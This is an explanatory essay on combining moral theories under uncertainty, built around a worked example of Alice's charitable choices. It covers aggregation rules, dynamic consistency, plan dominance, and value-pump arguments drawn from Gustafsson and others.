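# Dynamic consistency when an agent combines several moral theories over time

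## What is it to combine moral theories, and what makes an agent consistent over time?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires rather than about the facts. A person may know exactly what each of her options would bring about and still not know which one she ought to take. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenist theologians in the seventeenth century held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to moral uncertainty late in the twentieth century and have given it sustained attention since Ted Lockhart published a book on it in 2000.

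*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives an everyday case. Alice has £20, which she can spend on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all this, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, among others, hold that what Alice ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about the facts, not on her beliefs about morality. Harman argues that otherwise ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, and she thinks it does not. The usual reply is that Alice has to decide somehow and has only her uncertain beliefs to go on. The rules in this section all presuppose that reply.

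### Credence, choiceworthiness and exchange rates

Suppose that Alice would share the meal with a friend who has had a bad month, and that she could also split the money between a cheaper meal and two nets. She gives some credence to each of two theories. The partial view holds that people owe most to those close to them, while the impartial view holds that a stranger's welfare counts for as much as a friend's. The friend, the third option and all the figures are invented for illustration.

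| Option | Partial view (credence 0.6) | Impartial view (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner (£20 on the restaurant) | 10 | 0 |
| Half and half (£10 meal, two nets) | 8 | 20 |
| Nets (£20 on four nets) | 0 | 40 |

Credence is Alice's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a theory is correct. The numbers in the columns are choiceworthiness, which is how strongly a theory favours each option on its own scale. Some theories only rank the options, but for the two in the table, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers are also meaningful. On the partial view, the drop from half and half to nets is four times as large as the drop from dinner to half and half.

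The numbers can't be compared directly across columns. Alice could double every figure in the right-hand column, or add seven to each, and the column would still express the same theory. So she can't infer which theory has more at stake from the fact that 40 is larger than 10. To compare the stakes, she needs an exchange rate, which here is the number of units on the partial scale that count as one unit on the impartial scale.

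Moral theories seldom specify how their units convert into a rival theory's, because each describes only how options compare if that theory is true. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives the example of total and average utilitarianism, which require an agent to maximize the sum and the average of well-being respectively. At the natural-looking rate of one unit of total well-being to one unit of average well-being, the average view would count for almost nothing in most choices, because a single act can easily change the total by many units but hardly ever changes the average by one. Any other rate seems arbitrary. Some theories don't even measure how much worse one act is than another. Kantian ethics, for example, sorts acts into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative and those that violate it, without specifying how many times worse murder is than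 lying.

### Six rules for one choice

An aggregation rule turns credences and the theories' verdicts into one choice. Six rules recur in the literature.

Under My Favourite Theory, an agent follows whichever theory she has most credence in. Under My Favourite Option, she chooses the option most likely to be right, found by adding up her credences in the theories that rank each option first. The two rules agree when there are only two theories, unless there are ties, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose Alice's 0.6 credence in the partial view divides evenly between two versions, one based on friendship and the other on promises, and both rank dinner first. My Favourite Option still selects dinner, because the two versions have a total credence of 0.6. My Favourite Theory now selects nets, because the impartial view, at 0.4, has become the largest single theory. My Favourite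 Theory's verdict therefore depends on how one counts theories. Gustafsson and Olle Torpman once proposed treating two views as the same theory only if the agent is certain never to face a case in which they disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the worry that, if theories are divided this finely, the agent may have less than one per cent credence in her favourite.

The Borda rule, borrowed from voting, uses each theory's whole ranking. An option's score under a theory is the number of available options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The agent multiplies each score by her credence in the theory, adds the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

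Range normalization also uses the gaps between a theory's numbers. The agent rescales each theory's numbers so that the best available option gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then takes the credence-weighted sum. In variance normalization, she takes the same kind of sum but rescales the numbers so that every theory has the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Unlike the range, which depends only on the best and worst options, the variance also depends on where the other options fall between them.

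Maximizing expected choiceworthiness skips the statistics and relies on a stated exchange rate. If C₁ and C₂ are the credences, W₁ and W₂ the choiceworthiness functions, and r the number of units of the first theory that count as one unit of the second, the expected choiceworthiness of an option a is

EC(a) = C₁ × W₁(a) + C₂ × r × W₂(a).

Applied to Alice's table, the six rules give these scores:

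| Rule | Dinner | Half and half | Nets | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory (partial view's own numbers) | 10 | 8 | 0 | Dinner |
| My Favourite Option (credence that it is right) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | Dinner |
| Borda rule | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | Dinner |
| Range normalization | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.40 | Half and half |
| Variance normalization (means set to 0) | 0.07 | 0.28 | −0.34 | Half and half |
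| Expected choiceworthiness, r = 1 | 6 | 12.8 | 16 | Nets |

The half-and-half compromise wins under the two normalizations because it is nearly as good as dinner on the partial view and halfway up the scale on the impartial one. The Borda rule doesn't reflect this because it uses only rankings, and the compromise is second in both.

The last row depends heavily on r. Expected choiceworthiness favours dinner if r is below 0.15, half and half if r is between 0.15 and 0.6, and nets if r is above 0.6. The two normalizations supply a value for r when none is given. Equal ranges give 0.25 and equal variances give about 0.26. Both calculate r from the available options, so a theory's influence can change when the options change.

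### From single choices to trees

So far Alice has made only one choice. MacAskill and colleagues allow an option to be an act, a plan of action or anything else that an agent can choose and assess, which leaves open what to do when one choice leads to another. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) remark that proposals in moral philosophy typically do not explicitly consider that decisions come in sequence. This omission is a problem in their own field, reinforcement learning, where software agents learn by trial and reward. Such an agent takes small actions instead of choosing directly among possible worlds, and those actions affect both what happens and which moral choices it will face next.

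A decision tree is the standard way to draw such a problem. Squares mark choice nodes, where the agent selects a branch, and circles mark chance nodes, where a random event selects it. Gustafsson adds learning nodes, where nothing random happens in the world and the agent only finds out something they previously had credences about.

Alice's choices form a small decision tree. She has already arranged the half-and-half option by booking a table for the cheaper meal and scheduling a £10 donation for midnight. In the morning, she can cancel the meal and send the whole £20 for nets, pay a £1 fee to make the current arrangement irrevocable, or leave things as they are. If she leaves them, in the evening she can either keep the arrangement or cancel the donation and spend the whole £20 on dinner. The fee leaves £9.50 for each half, so we can suppose that the locked arrangement is worth 7.5 on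 the partial view and 19 on the impartial view, compared with 8 and 20 without the fee.

An action is a single move in the tree, such as paying the fee. A plan, or policy, specifies what to do in every situation the agent may reach. Alice has four plans: send everything for nets, pay the fee, leave the arrangement alone and keep to it, or leave it alone and later switch to dinner. A trajectory is what actually happens, for instance that Alice left the arrangement alone in the morning and switched in the evening. When a tree contains chance or learning nodes, one policy can lead to many different trajectories, and a policy that was sound when Alice chose it may lead to an unlucky one.

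### Three ways to face a tree

Suppose Alice uses range normalization and reapplies it at each node. Where she ends up depends on how, in the morning, she treats the evening's choice.

A myopic chooser makes each choice as if no other were coming. In the morning she scores nets at 0.40, the locked arrangement at 0.56 and the current arrangement at 0.62, so she leaves the arrangement unchanged. By evening only two options remain. Under each theory, the favoured option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so credence alone decides. Dinner wins by 0.6 to 0.4, and she cancels the donation.

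Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) distinguishes this from naive choice, in which the agent surveys whole plans, picks the best, and takes its first step without asking whether she will carry it through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats the two as one. In Alice's tree, both lead to the same actions. The plan of leaving the arrangement alone in the morning and keeping to it in the evening scores highest of the four, at 0.68, so a naive Alice also leaves it alone in the morning and switches to dinner in the evening.

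A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction: she predicts her later choices and works backwards from them. The stock example is Ulysses, who would most like to hear the sirens and sail on freely, but foresees that he would stay with them and has his crew tie him to the mast. Sophisticated Alice sees that leaving the arrangement alone would lead to dinner. Her morning options are nets at 0.40, dinner at 0.60 and the locked arrangement at 0.64, so she pays the fee. A known weakness of backward induction is that it can require an agent to trust her future rationality even at nodes she could reach only by an irrational step. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson shows that this problem disappears where the recommended move ends the tree, as Alice's payment does.

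Resolute choice means adopting a plan and keeping to it, even when the agent would choose otherwise if she had never adopted it. If Alice is resolute, she leaves the arrangement alone in the morning and lets the donation go out at midnight. She gets the outcome she rated highest and pays no fee.

That looks like the best of the three results, but the method is contested. If by evening Alice prefers dinner, all things considered, keeping to the plan means acting against her own preference. A defender can answer that the plan still serves her, because following it beats what she could have expected without any plan. Gustafsson responds that this comparison mattered in the morning but no longer matters by the evening, when the only alternative to keeping the arrangement is one she likes better. She might instead revise her preferences to fit the plan, but that gives up the preferences that caused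 the trouble without showing that they were sound. Or she might care about keeping her word to herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that this concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and that once it is included, she is simply doing what she prefers. On moral uncertainty in particular, Gustafsson also sees no reason why one moment should have authority over all the later ones.

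### Dynamic consistency, separability and plan dominance

An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later point, she carries out the plan she judged best earlier, provided nothing has happened that the plan did not allow for. Myopic or naive Alice fails this test. Between morning and evening she learned nothing and her credences did not change; nets just became unavailable, as she knew they would. Sophisticated Alice foresees what she will do in the evening, but she still doesn't use the plan she rated highest in the morning, because she cannot rely on herself to complete it.

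Separability requires that a choice not depend on options that are no longer available. Alice's evening switch satisfies this requirement because she considered only what she could still do. While nets were available, the partial view's values ranged from 0 to 10, and the half-and-half option, at 8, was near the top. Without nets, the values range from 8 to 10, and the same option is at the bottom. Resolute Alice violates separability because her reason for keeping the arrangement depends on a comparison that included nets. Gustafsson finds it implausible that unavailable options should matter to a conscientious person. He grants that the principle may seem less compelling to someone who rejects consequentialism, the family of views on which only outcomes count, so he lets the theories in his examples be forms of consequentialism.

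Keeping to a plan and ignoring what is no longer possible are both attractive demands, but Alice can meet only one of them if she uses this rule in this tree.

Plan dominance requires an agent not to follow a plan if another available plan has higher expected value conditional on each theory she has credence in. Alice calculates each plan's expected value twice, once assuming that the partial view is true and once assuming that the impartial view is true. She compares plans only under the same theory, so the requirement needs no exchange rate between theories. Sophisticated Alice violates it by paying the fee to lock the arrangement. That plan has an expected value of 7.5 on the partial view and 19 on the impartial view, while keeping to the arrangement without locking it would give 8 and 20.

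One might object that the better plan was never open to Alice, because in the morning she could not make her evening self go through with it. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers the same objection about ordinary preferences. The first choice may well be reasonable given how the agent will choose later, but whatever makes her choose that way later is at fault. In Alice's case, that is her rule. Gustafsson argues that all six rules except expected choiceworthiness, not just Alice's, fail plan dominance in some tree when the agent applies them to the options available at each node.

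### Changing course after news

Alice may still change her mind. Suppose instead that all three original options stay open until evening, and that in the afternoon she will read a new article on duties to strangers. She thinks it equally likely to support either view. Her credence in the impartial view will rise from 0.4 to 0.7 if the article supports that view, and fall to 0.1 if it supports the partial view. The average of 0.7 and 0.1 is her current credence of 0.4, as it should be, because if she expected her credence to rise on balance, she ought to have raised it already. Assume that she maximizes expected choiceworthiness at a fixed exchange rate of 0.25.

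On Alice's morning credences, half and half scores best, with 6.8 against 6 for dinner and 4 for nets. After an article favouring the impartial view, nets score 7, half and half 5.9 and dinner 3. After one favouring the partial view, dinner scores 9, half and half 7.7 and nets 1. So she will abandon half and half whichever article she reads. This is consistent, because a good plan specifies what to do after each piece of news, and she carries out her best plan by changing course. Half and half was only the best thing to do without reading the article. In the morning, the plan "nets if the article supports the impartial view, dinner if it supports the partial view" has an expected choiceworthiness of 8, the average of 7 and 9, while "half and half whatever the article argues" has 6.8.

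This is an instance of a general result that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports. An agent who maximizes expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on her decision. The result assumes that she learns by conditionalization, so when she becomes certain of something, she adopts the credences she previously held conditional on it. The result also bears on another of Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice, that a resolute follower of My Favourite Theory would have to ignore moral evidence that arrives after she has made her plan. Such an agent picks the plan that is best according to one theory and sticks to it, whereas Alice's plan includes her response to the evidence.

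The same example shows how to compute an expectation conditional on a theory when the agent expects new evidence. The article is more likely to support a view if that view is true. Given Alice's credences, if the partial view is true, the article has a 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.75 chance of supporting it. If the impartial view is true, the corresponding chance is 0.7 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 0.875. Conditional on the partial view, her plan has an expected value of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, slightly below the 8 she would get from half and half. Conditional on the impartial view, its expected value is 0.875 × 40 = 35, well above 20. Neither plan dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on the exchange rate. Alice would be inconsistent if she read the article, found that it supported the impartial view, as she had thought it might, and then ordered dinner.

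## Can an agent choose well at every step and still lose by every theory's standard?

Alice's £1 fee was a loss by both of her theories, and she paid it because she followed a rule that sounds fair at every step. Other rules can also lead to such losses, some through just a short series of swaps. In 2014, Gustafsson and Torpman gave an example for My Favourite Option with three options and three theories, each with a constant credence of 1/3. As an illustration, suppose Alice has pledged £20 to a clinic and can still move the pledge to a school or a nature reserve.

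| Recipient | T1 (credence 1/3) | T2 (credence 1/3) | T3 (credence 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| School | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reserve | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Each recipient is best on one theory, so if Alice compares all three at once, each has a 1/3 chance of being the right choice, and My Favourite Option permits any of them. If she compares only the school and the clinic, the school has a 2/3 chance of being better, because T2 and T3 rank it higher. Similarly, T1 and T2 rank the reserve above the school, and T1 and T3 rank the clinic above the reserve. Her pairwise choices therefore form a cycle, as majority votes do when three voters rank three candidates in these orders.

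Someone offers to move the pledge from the clinic to the school, then from the school to the reserve, then from the reserve back to the clinic for a 50p fee, which comes out of the donation. Suppose the fee reduces the donation's value by 0.1 on each theory. Alice accepts every offer, because each time two of the three theories favour the swap. Her pledge ends up back with the clinic, but it is now worth 1.9, −0.1 and 0.9 on the three theories, down from 2, 0 and 1. This is a value pump, a sequence of offers that an agent accepts under her rule and that leaves her worse off by every theory she has credence in.

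The same pump works against the Borda rule and the two normalizations if Alice applies them to one pair of options at a time. For any pair, each rule scores every theory's preferred option above the other by the same amount, so Alice chooses the option favoured by theories with more total credence.

My Favourite Theory does better. If Alice has slightly more credence in T1 than in each of the others, which breaks the tie, she refuses the first swap because T1 ranks the clinic above the school. As long as her credences stay fixed, she follows a single ranking throughout. Gustafsson and Torpman counted this immunity to value pumps as an advantage of the rule. If the favourite theory itself ranks options in a circle, its follower can still be pumped, but Gustafsson blames the theory rather than the rule.

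Gustafsson also uses the cycle to answer the complaint that My Favourite Theory's verdict depends on how one counts theories. MacAskill pressed this complaint with the case of someone who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, but who divides that credence among so many versions that utilitarianism becomes the favourite. Gustafsson answers that the complaint rests either on the idea behind My Favourite Option, which leads to cycles, or on the assumption that the versions naturally belong together, in which case a defender of My Favourite Theory can group them too. A critic could make the weaker claim that a theory with tiny credence should not determine the choice. Gustafsson thinks this also leads to cycles, just as supermajority voting produces the same paradoxes as majority voting, only less often.

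### Can foresight stop the pump?

So far, Alice has considered each offer in isolation. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, accept that a money pump is convincing only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone with more information need not be irrational. Suppose Alice knows the whole series and reasons backwards from the last offer. There, she would pay the fee to move from the reserve to the clinic. Accepting the middle offer would therefore leave her with the clinic minus the fee. T2 and T3 rank the school above that, so she would refuse it. Her first choice is effectively between the clinic and the school. She moves the pledge to the school, keeps it there and pays nothing.

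Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that works despite this reasoning if the exploiter is persistent, meaning that a refused offer is repeated in the next round. There are still three rounds, and Alice will accept the swap offered in the last one whatever she holds. If she took the first swap, she holds the school in the second round. Accepting the next offer then leads to the clinic minus the fee, while refusing leads to the reserve, so she would accept. If she refused the first swap, accepting in the second round leads to the reserve and refusing leads to the school, so she would accept and finish with the reserve. Her first choice is therefore between finishing with the clinic minus the fee and finishing with the reserve. She takes the first swap and then the other two, and ends up with the clinic minus the fee.

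This pump still has the known weakness of backward induction, because Alice must trust her later choices even after mistakenly refusing the first swap. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed the Upfront Money Pump to avoid that. Alice's pledge again starts with the clinic. She can pay the fee straight away to keep it there for good. If she declines, she can move it to the reserve, and if she declines that too, to the school. Accepting any offer ends the series.

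The argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that declining to pay is rational. Alice then reaches the reserve offer without having made a mistake, so she is still rational and still trusts herself. Suppose that declining the reserve is rational too. She would then expect to accept the school, which she favours over the clinic. But she favours the reserve over the school, so declining the reserve is not rational, and she would take it. Declining to pay therefore leads to the reserve. She favours the clinic minus the fee over the reserve, so declining to pay is not rational either. Hence she must pay for an arrangement that she could have kept for nothing.

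In a longer series of the same kind, she can lose over a million dollars if a one-cent difference in cost never reverses her pairwise choices, however much she has already lost.

### Self-regulation

Ahmed (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, proposed a different defence for people with circular preferences, which *Money-Pump Arguments* calls self-regulation. A self-regulating agent considers which final results she would accept in a direct choice among all those her plans can reach. Where possible, she avoids any move that could lead, through choices she is permitted to make, to a result she would not accept. This rules out paying in the Upfront Money Pump. In a direct choice among the clinic, the school, the reserve and the clinic minus the fee, the last has no chance of being right, because the clinic without the fee is better on every theory. Gustafsson notes that MacAskill and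 colleagues cited Ahmed's defence approvingly when they questioned the force of value-pump arguments.

*Money-Pump Arguments* answers the self-regulation objection mainly with the proof by contradiction. The proof relies only on Alice's pairwise choices and on her remaining rational as long as she has made no mistake, and a self-regulating Alice has the same pairwise choices. If she declines to pay, she expects to get the reserve, which her own rule ranks below the clinic minus the fee. Ahmed replied that such an agent still avoids exploitation, even if backward induction shows her to be irrational. The book answers that the dispute is about whether she is rational, not whether she keeps her money. Ahmed also suggested that she should hold her later choices fixed and pick an option she would have chosen directly from all the available sequences. According to the book, this is more or less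 self-regulation again, so it assumes what it needs to prove.

There is also a pump that self-regulation cannot block. In a version adapted to Alice's pledge, a fair draw will assign her £20 to one of the three recipients. Before the draw, she can pay 50p to make the result final. If she doesn't, she can pay £1 after the draw to switch to the recipient she favours over the one drawn: from the clinic to the school, from the school to the reserve, or from the reserve to the clinic. Two of her three theories will favour the switch even at that price, so she knows she will make it.

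On every theory, the draw is worth 1 on average if she leaves it alone, because the three values are 0, 1 and 2. Paying 50p to make it final reduces this to 0.9. Switching costs £1 and only reshuffles the recipients, so each is still equally likely and the average falls to 0.8. By all three theories, she should let the draw stand and pay nothing, but she cannot rely on herself to do that. Both moves she could make before the draw lead to something she would never have chosen directly. Self-regulation therefore forbids neither, and she pays the 50p.

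These arguments assume that being open to exploitation is a sign of irrationality. Rabinowicz questioned that assumption in his original paper, and he and Gustafsson explicitly set the question aside in 2020. One could also object that Alice will probably never meet anyone who makes such offers. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that whether a person is rational should not depend on which situations she happens to face.

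For moral theories, the argument doesn't need an exploiter. John Cantwell devised a tree in which the agent first picks one of three branches. On the first, Alice would choose between the reserve and the clinic minus the fee; on the second, between the school and the reserve minus the fee; and on the third, between the clinic and the school minus the fee. On every branch, she pays the fee for something she could have had free on another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz deny that this is a money pump, because nobody can count on profiting from it. Plan dominance, however, only requires that some available plan be better on every theory than the one she follows, and here one always is. Cantwell's tree therefore counts against My Favourite Option without any assumption about how well Alice predicts herself. The test does need a limit, because with infinitely many plans, each worse than another, it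 would forbid all of them, even for someone certain of one theory. That problem doesn't arise in this section, where all the trees are finite.

### When news changes the favourite theory

The 2014 defence of My Favourite Theory assumed that the agent's credences stay fixed, in which case following the rule does not lead to a series of choices that loses by every theory's standard. In 2022, Gustafsson showed that it can when credences change, and he now rejects the rule.

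Gustafsson begins with a single choice, Case One. Alice has a credence of 0.6 in the partial view and 0.4 in the impartial view. She can go up, which is worth 5 on the partial view and 1 on the impartial view, or down, which is worth 4 on both. Going up is like buying a lavish present for a friend, and going down is like a compromise between the friend and strangers. Under My Favourite Theory, she should go up. Critics of the rule object that she would then give up three units on the impartial view to gain one on the partial view. Gustafsson replies that this comparison presupposes an exchange rate between the two views.

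Case Two produces a loss that needs no such comparison. Alice starts with a credence of 1/2 in each view. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, and she thinks it equally likely to be either. The argument will raise her credence in the view it supports to 0.6. If it supports the partial view, she faces node *a*, which is Case One again. If it supports the impartial view, she faces node *b*, where going up is worth 1 on the partial view and 5 on the impartial view, and going down is again worth 4 on both. Five of the six rules go up at both nodes. Because of the symmetry, the scores are the same at each:

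| Rule | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory (leading theory's own numbers) | 5 | 4 |
| My Favourite Option (credence that it is right) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Borda rule | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Range normalization | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Variance normalization (means set to 0) | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Because each node has only two options, range normalization counts a gap of one as much as a gap of three, so credence again determines the choice. One partial unit is in effect worth three impartial units at *a* but only a third of an impartial unit at *b*. The implied exchange rate has changed ninefold, although the new argument had nothing to do with units.

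Before Alice hears about the paper's argument, she can calculate what each plan is worth if a given theory is true, using the same method as for the article on duties to strangers. If the partial view is true, there is a 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 chance that the argument supports it. Going up at both nodes is then worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The same calculation gives 3.4 for the impartial view.

| Plan | Expected value if the partial view is true | Expected value if the impartial view is true |
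|---|---|---|
| Up at *a*, up at *b* | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Up at *a*, down at *b* | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Down at *a*, up at *b* | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Down at *a*, down at *b* | 4 | 4 |

Going down at both nodes is better than going up at both, whichever view is true. The five rules therefore violate plan dominance. If the partial view is true, going up gains one unit 60% of the time and loses three units 40% of the time, an average loss of 0.6 units.

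In general, if the news raises the supported theory's credence by ε, going up at both nodes is worth 3 + 4ε by each theory, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below 1/4. With these numbers, stronger news removes the problem, since going up at both is worth 4.2 at a credence of 0.8. But a larger loss brings the problem back. If going up meant a loss of ten units by the other theory instead of three, it would be a bad plan even with news that raised the credence to 0.9, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. The case does require news that can change which theory has the higher credence. Someone who will remain confident in the partial view whatever the paper argues will go up at *a* and down at *b*, and no other plan dominates that.

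Gustafsson answers a possible objection that it is odd to judge plans at a point where Alice has nothing to decide. He adds an earlier choice between two copies of the same tree, and the comparison between plans is the same whichever copy she picks. He also considers Christian Tarsney's variant of the rule, which pools theories whose contents allow comparison before selecting a favourite. This variant gives the same verdicts if the two theories in Case Two are not comparable in this way.

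The table of plans has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose one person chooses at *a* and cares only about partial value, and another chooses at *b* and cares only about impartial value. Each does better by going up, whatever the other does, so they end up with 3.4 each, when they would have had 4 each if neither had gone up.

Brian Hedden has used the Prisoner's Dilemma to resist money-pump arguments. He argues that if rational players can end up with an outcome that is worse for everyone, such an outcome need not show that a single agent is irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that the dilemma depends on the players having different preferences, whereas a person whose preferences stay the same should be able to coordinate with herself. That reply does not directly apply to Case Two, because Alice follows a different theory at each node if she uses My Favourite Theory. Still,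 her credences at the two nodes differ only because of what she learned, and the difference is modest. The rule turns this difference into complete opposition by giving the less credible theory no weight.

### Conditioning and imaging

The figure of 3.4 depends on using 0.6, not 0.5, as the chance that the argument supports the partial view if that view is true. Someone might object that a moral theory's truth can't affect what a journal prints, so Alice should suppose that the partial view is true while leaving everything else as it is.

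The philosopher David Lewis described such a procedure, called imaging. Alice moves her credence in each possible world where the partial view is false to the most similar world where it is true. The chance that the argument supports the partial view then stays at 1/2, because the most similar world contains the same paper. Conditioning instead discards the worlds where the partial view is false and scales up her credence in the rest.

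Switching to imaging would not help My Favourite Theory in Case Two. Going up at both nodes would be worth (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3 by each theory, still below 4, however strong the news is. Gustafsson rejects imaging because of how it treats expected choiceworthiness. In his Case Three, the news raises the supported theory's credence to 3/4. Going up has the same values as in Case Two, but going down is worth 2 on the supported theory and 6 on the other. At an exchange rate of one to one, an agent who maximizes expected choiceworthiness goes up at each node, because going up has an expected value of 4 and going down has 3.

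| Case and plan | Value by each theory, conditioning | Value by each theory, imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Case Two, up at both | 3.4 | 3 |
| Case Two, down at both | 4 | 4 |
| Case Three, up at both | 4 | 3 |
| Case Three, down at both | 3 | 4 |

A version of plan dominance based on imaging would therefore forbid what expected choiceworthiness recommends in Case Three. Gustafsson takes this as a reason to reject that version, because he finds expected choiceworthiness plausible when non-arbitrary comparisons between theories are possible.

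Case Three also gives someone who doubts expected choiceworthiness a reason to prefer conditioning to imaging. If Alice goes down at both nodes, she always acts in favour of the theory that the new argument has just made less credible. This plan does better under imaging only because imaging makes the argument no more likely to support the true theory than the false one. If Alice believed that, the argument would not be evidence, and she should not change her credences when she reads it. Conditioning therefore fits better with her reasons for updating.

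### Separating the news from the stakes

One feature of Case Two is artificial. The paper that changes Alice's credences also determines whether her friend or a group of strangers needs help, and so which choice she will face. Gustafsson removes this link in Case Four.

Alice again starts at 1/2 and learns which view the new argument supports. A random event unconnected to the paper then determines, with equal chances, which of two dilemmas she faces. In one, going up is worth 7 on the partial view and 1 on the impartial view. In the other, these values are swapped. Going down is worth 6 on both views in either dilemma. There are now four choice nodes, because either dilemma can follow either piece of news.

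My Favourite Theory goes up when the dilemma happens to suit the theory that the news supports, and down otherwise. My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and the two normalizations make the same choices. Suppose that the partial view is true. If the argument supports it, Alice gets 7 in one dilemma and 6 in the other, an average of 6.5. If the argument supports the impartial view, she gets 6 and 1, an average of 3.5. The plan as a whole is worth

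(1/2 + ε) × 6.5 + (1/2 − ε) × 3.5 = 5 + 3ε,

and the calculation for the impartial view gives the same result. Going down at every node is worth 6. With ε at 0.1, the five rules achieve 5.3 by each theory, and they fall short of 6 whenever ε is below 1/3. The problem in Case Two therefore did not come from the link between the news and the stakes. It is enough that the favourite may change and that each theory sometimes has more to lose than the other has to gain, as judged against what that same theory would gain on other occasions.

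### Must every rule without exchange rates fail?

Gustafsson generalizes from these cases to any rule that does without exchange rates. Without an exchange rate, we know only that the two theories in Case One disagree about two options and that one theory is slightly more credible. He finds it hard to see what a conscientious person could do except follow the more credible theory and go up. Node *a* of Case Two is the same choice, and separability requires Alice to ignore node *b*, which she can no longer reach. So she must also go up at *a* and, by symmetry, at *b*. But going up at both nodes violates plan dominance. Any such rule must therefore violate either plan dominance or separability. The rules violate separability if she applies them to whole plans at the outset and then sticks to the result.

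The argument depends mostly on the step about following the more credible theory, and "hard to see" does not prove that step. In a conflict between two options, a rule might instead, for example, toss a weighted coin, so that each theory prevails in proportion to its credence. This does not help, because if Alice goes up with probability *q* at each node of Case Two, her plan is worth 4 + 0.6*q* − 0.4 × 3*q* = 4 − 0.6*q* by each theory, which is below 4 unless she never goes up.

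Always siding with the less credible theory would produce the right choices in Case Two, but only by luck. If we swap the values of going up at the two nodes, so that going up is worth 1 on the partial view and 5 on the impartial view at *a*, and the reverse at *b*, the less credible theory favours going up at each node. Following it is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 by each theory, against 4 for going down. Any positive chance of following the more credible theory makes a plan worse by both theories' standards in Case Two, and any positive chance of following the less credible one does so in the altered tree. Gustafsson could therefore weaken his premise. The rule need not follow the more credible theory, as long as it treats two-option conflicts with the same credences in the same way.

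A rule that permits both options in such a conflict is harder to dismiss. Alice could follow it and still go down at both nodes. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls a pump forcing if the agent's rule requires every step towards the loss, and non-forcing if the rule only permits those steps. Case Two would be forcing for My Favourite Theory and non-forcing for the permissive rule.

The book argues that if a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's credences and preferences are rational, at least one choice in the sequence must be irrational. Otherwise, the prohibition on the sequence could never guide her. This principle does not settle Case Two, because Alice never makes both choices. If she goes up at *a*, what she actually does fits both the dominated plan and the plan of going up at *a* and down at *b*, which no other plan dominates.

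The permissive rule avoids direct refutation in this way, but if it always permits both options, it permits Alice to follow the dominated plan. It could exclude that plan only by making the permissibility of going up at *a* depend on what she would have done at *b*. Once she is at *a*, she can't reach *b*, so this would violate separability. The permissive rule would also give her no guidance in a two-option conflict, even when she is 99% confident in one of the theories.

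Another response would be to look for information that distinguishes a serious loss from a trivial one without comparing theories. The choice itself doesn't contain this information, because only the ratios between gaps are meaningful within a theory, and two options have just one gap between them. Alice could measure that gap against something outside the choice, such as the worst wrong that each theory recognizes. But if she uses the same benchmarks everywhere, she sets an exchange rate between one theory's losses and the other's. If she takes the benchmarks from branches she can no longer reach, she violates separability. The premise therefore withstands these tests for rules that must give definite advice, although it has less force against a rule that can permit either option.

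A remaining question is whether plan dominance and separability are both reasonable demands. Johanna Thoma has argued that money pumps for ordinary preferences rest on two different standards: doing well given the prospects open at each moment, and doing well given the prospects that were open at the start. On her account, neither standard supports the whole argument alone, and the two conflict for the preferences being criticized. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that the conflict is itself a sign that something is wrong with those preferences, because people who maximize expected utility can always meet both standards. The reply also applies to moral theories, since expected choiceworthiness with a constant exchange rate satisfies both plan dominance and separability.

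Someone who shares Rabinowicz's view that rationality in action is a local rather than a global requirement could still refuse to judge Alice by her whole plan. At node *a* she has done what the more credible theory recommends, and no option there was better according to both theories. But on this defence, she has to accept a result she could foresee. Before reading the paper, she knows that going down at both nodes has the higher expected value whichever theory is true. Gustafsson also leaves open the possibility that it is irrational to divide one's credence between moral theories at all. Alice would then have no theories to combine, but she would still have to work out which one to be certain of.

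## Why does a theory's influence change when the options change?

In Case Two, Alice lost out by both theories' standards because news changed her credences. A change in her options can also make her abandon her own plans, even when her credences stay fixed. This happened in the bed-net tree, where she switched to dinner only because nets had become unavailable. Both normalizations and the Borda rule can produce such reversals.

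### Lockhart's equity principle

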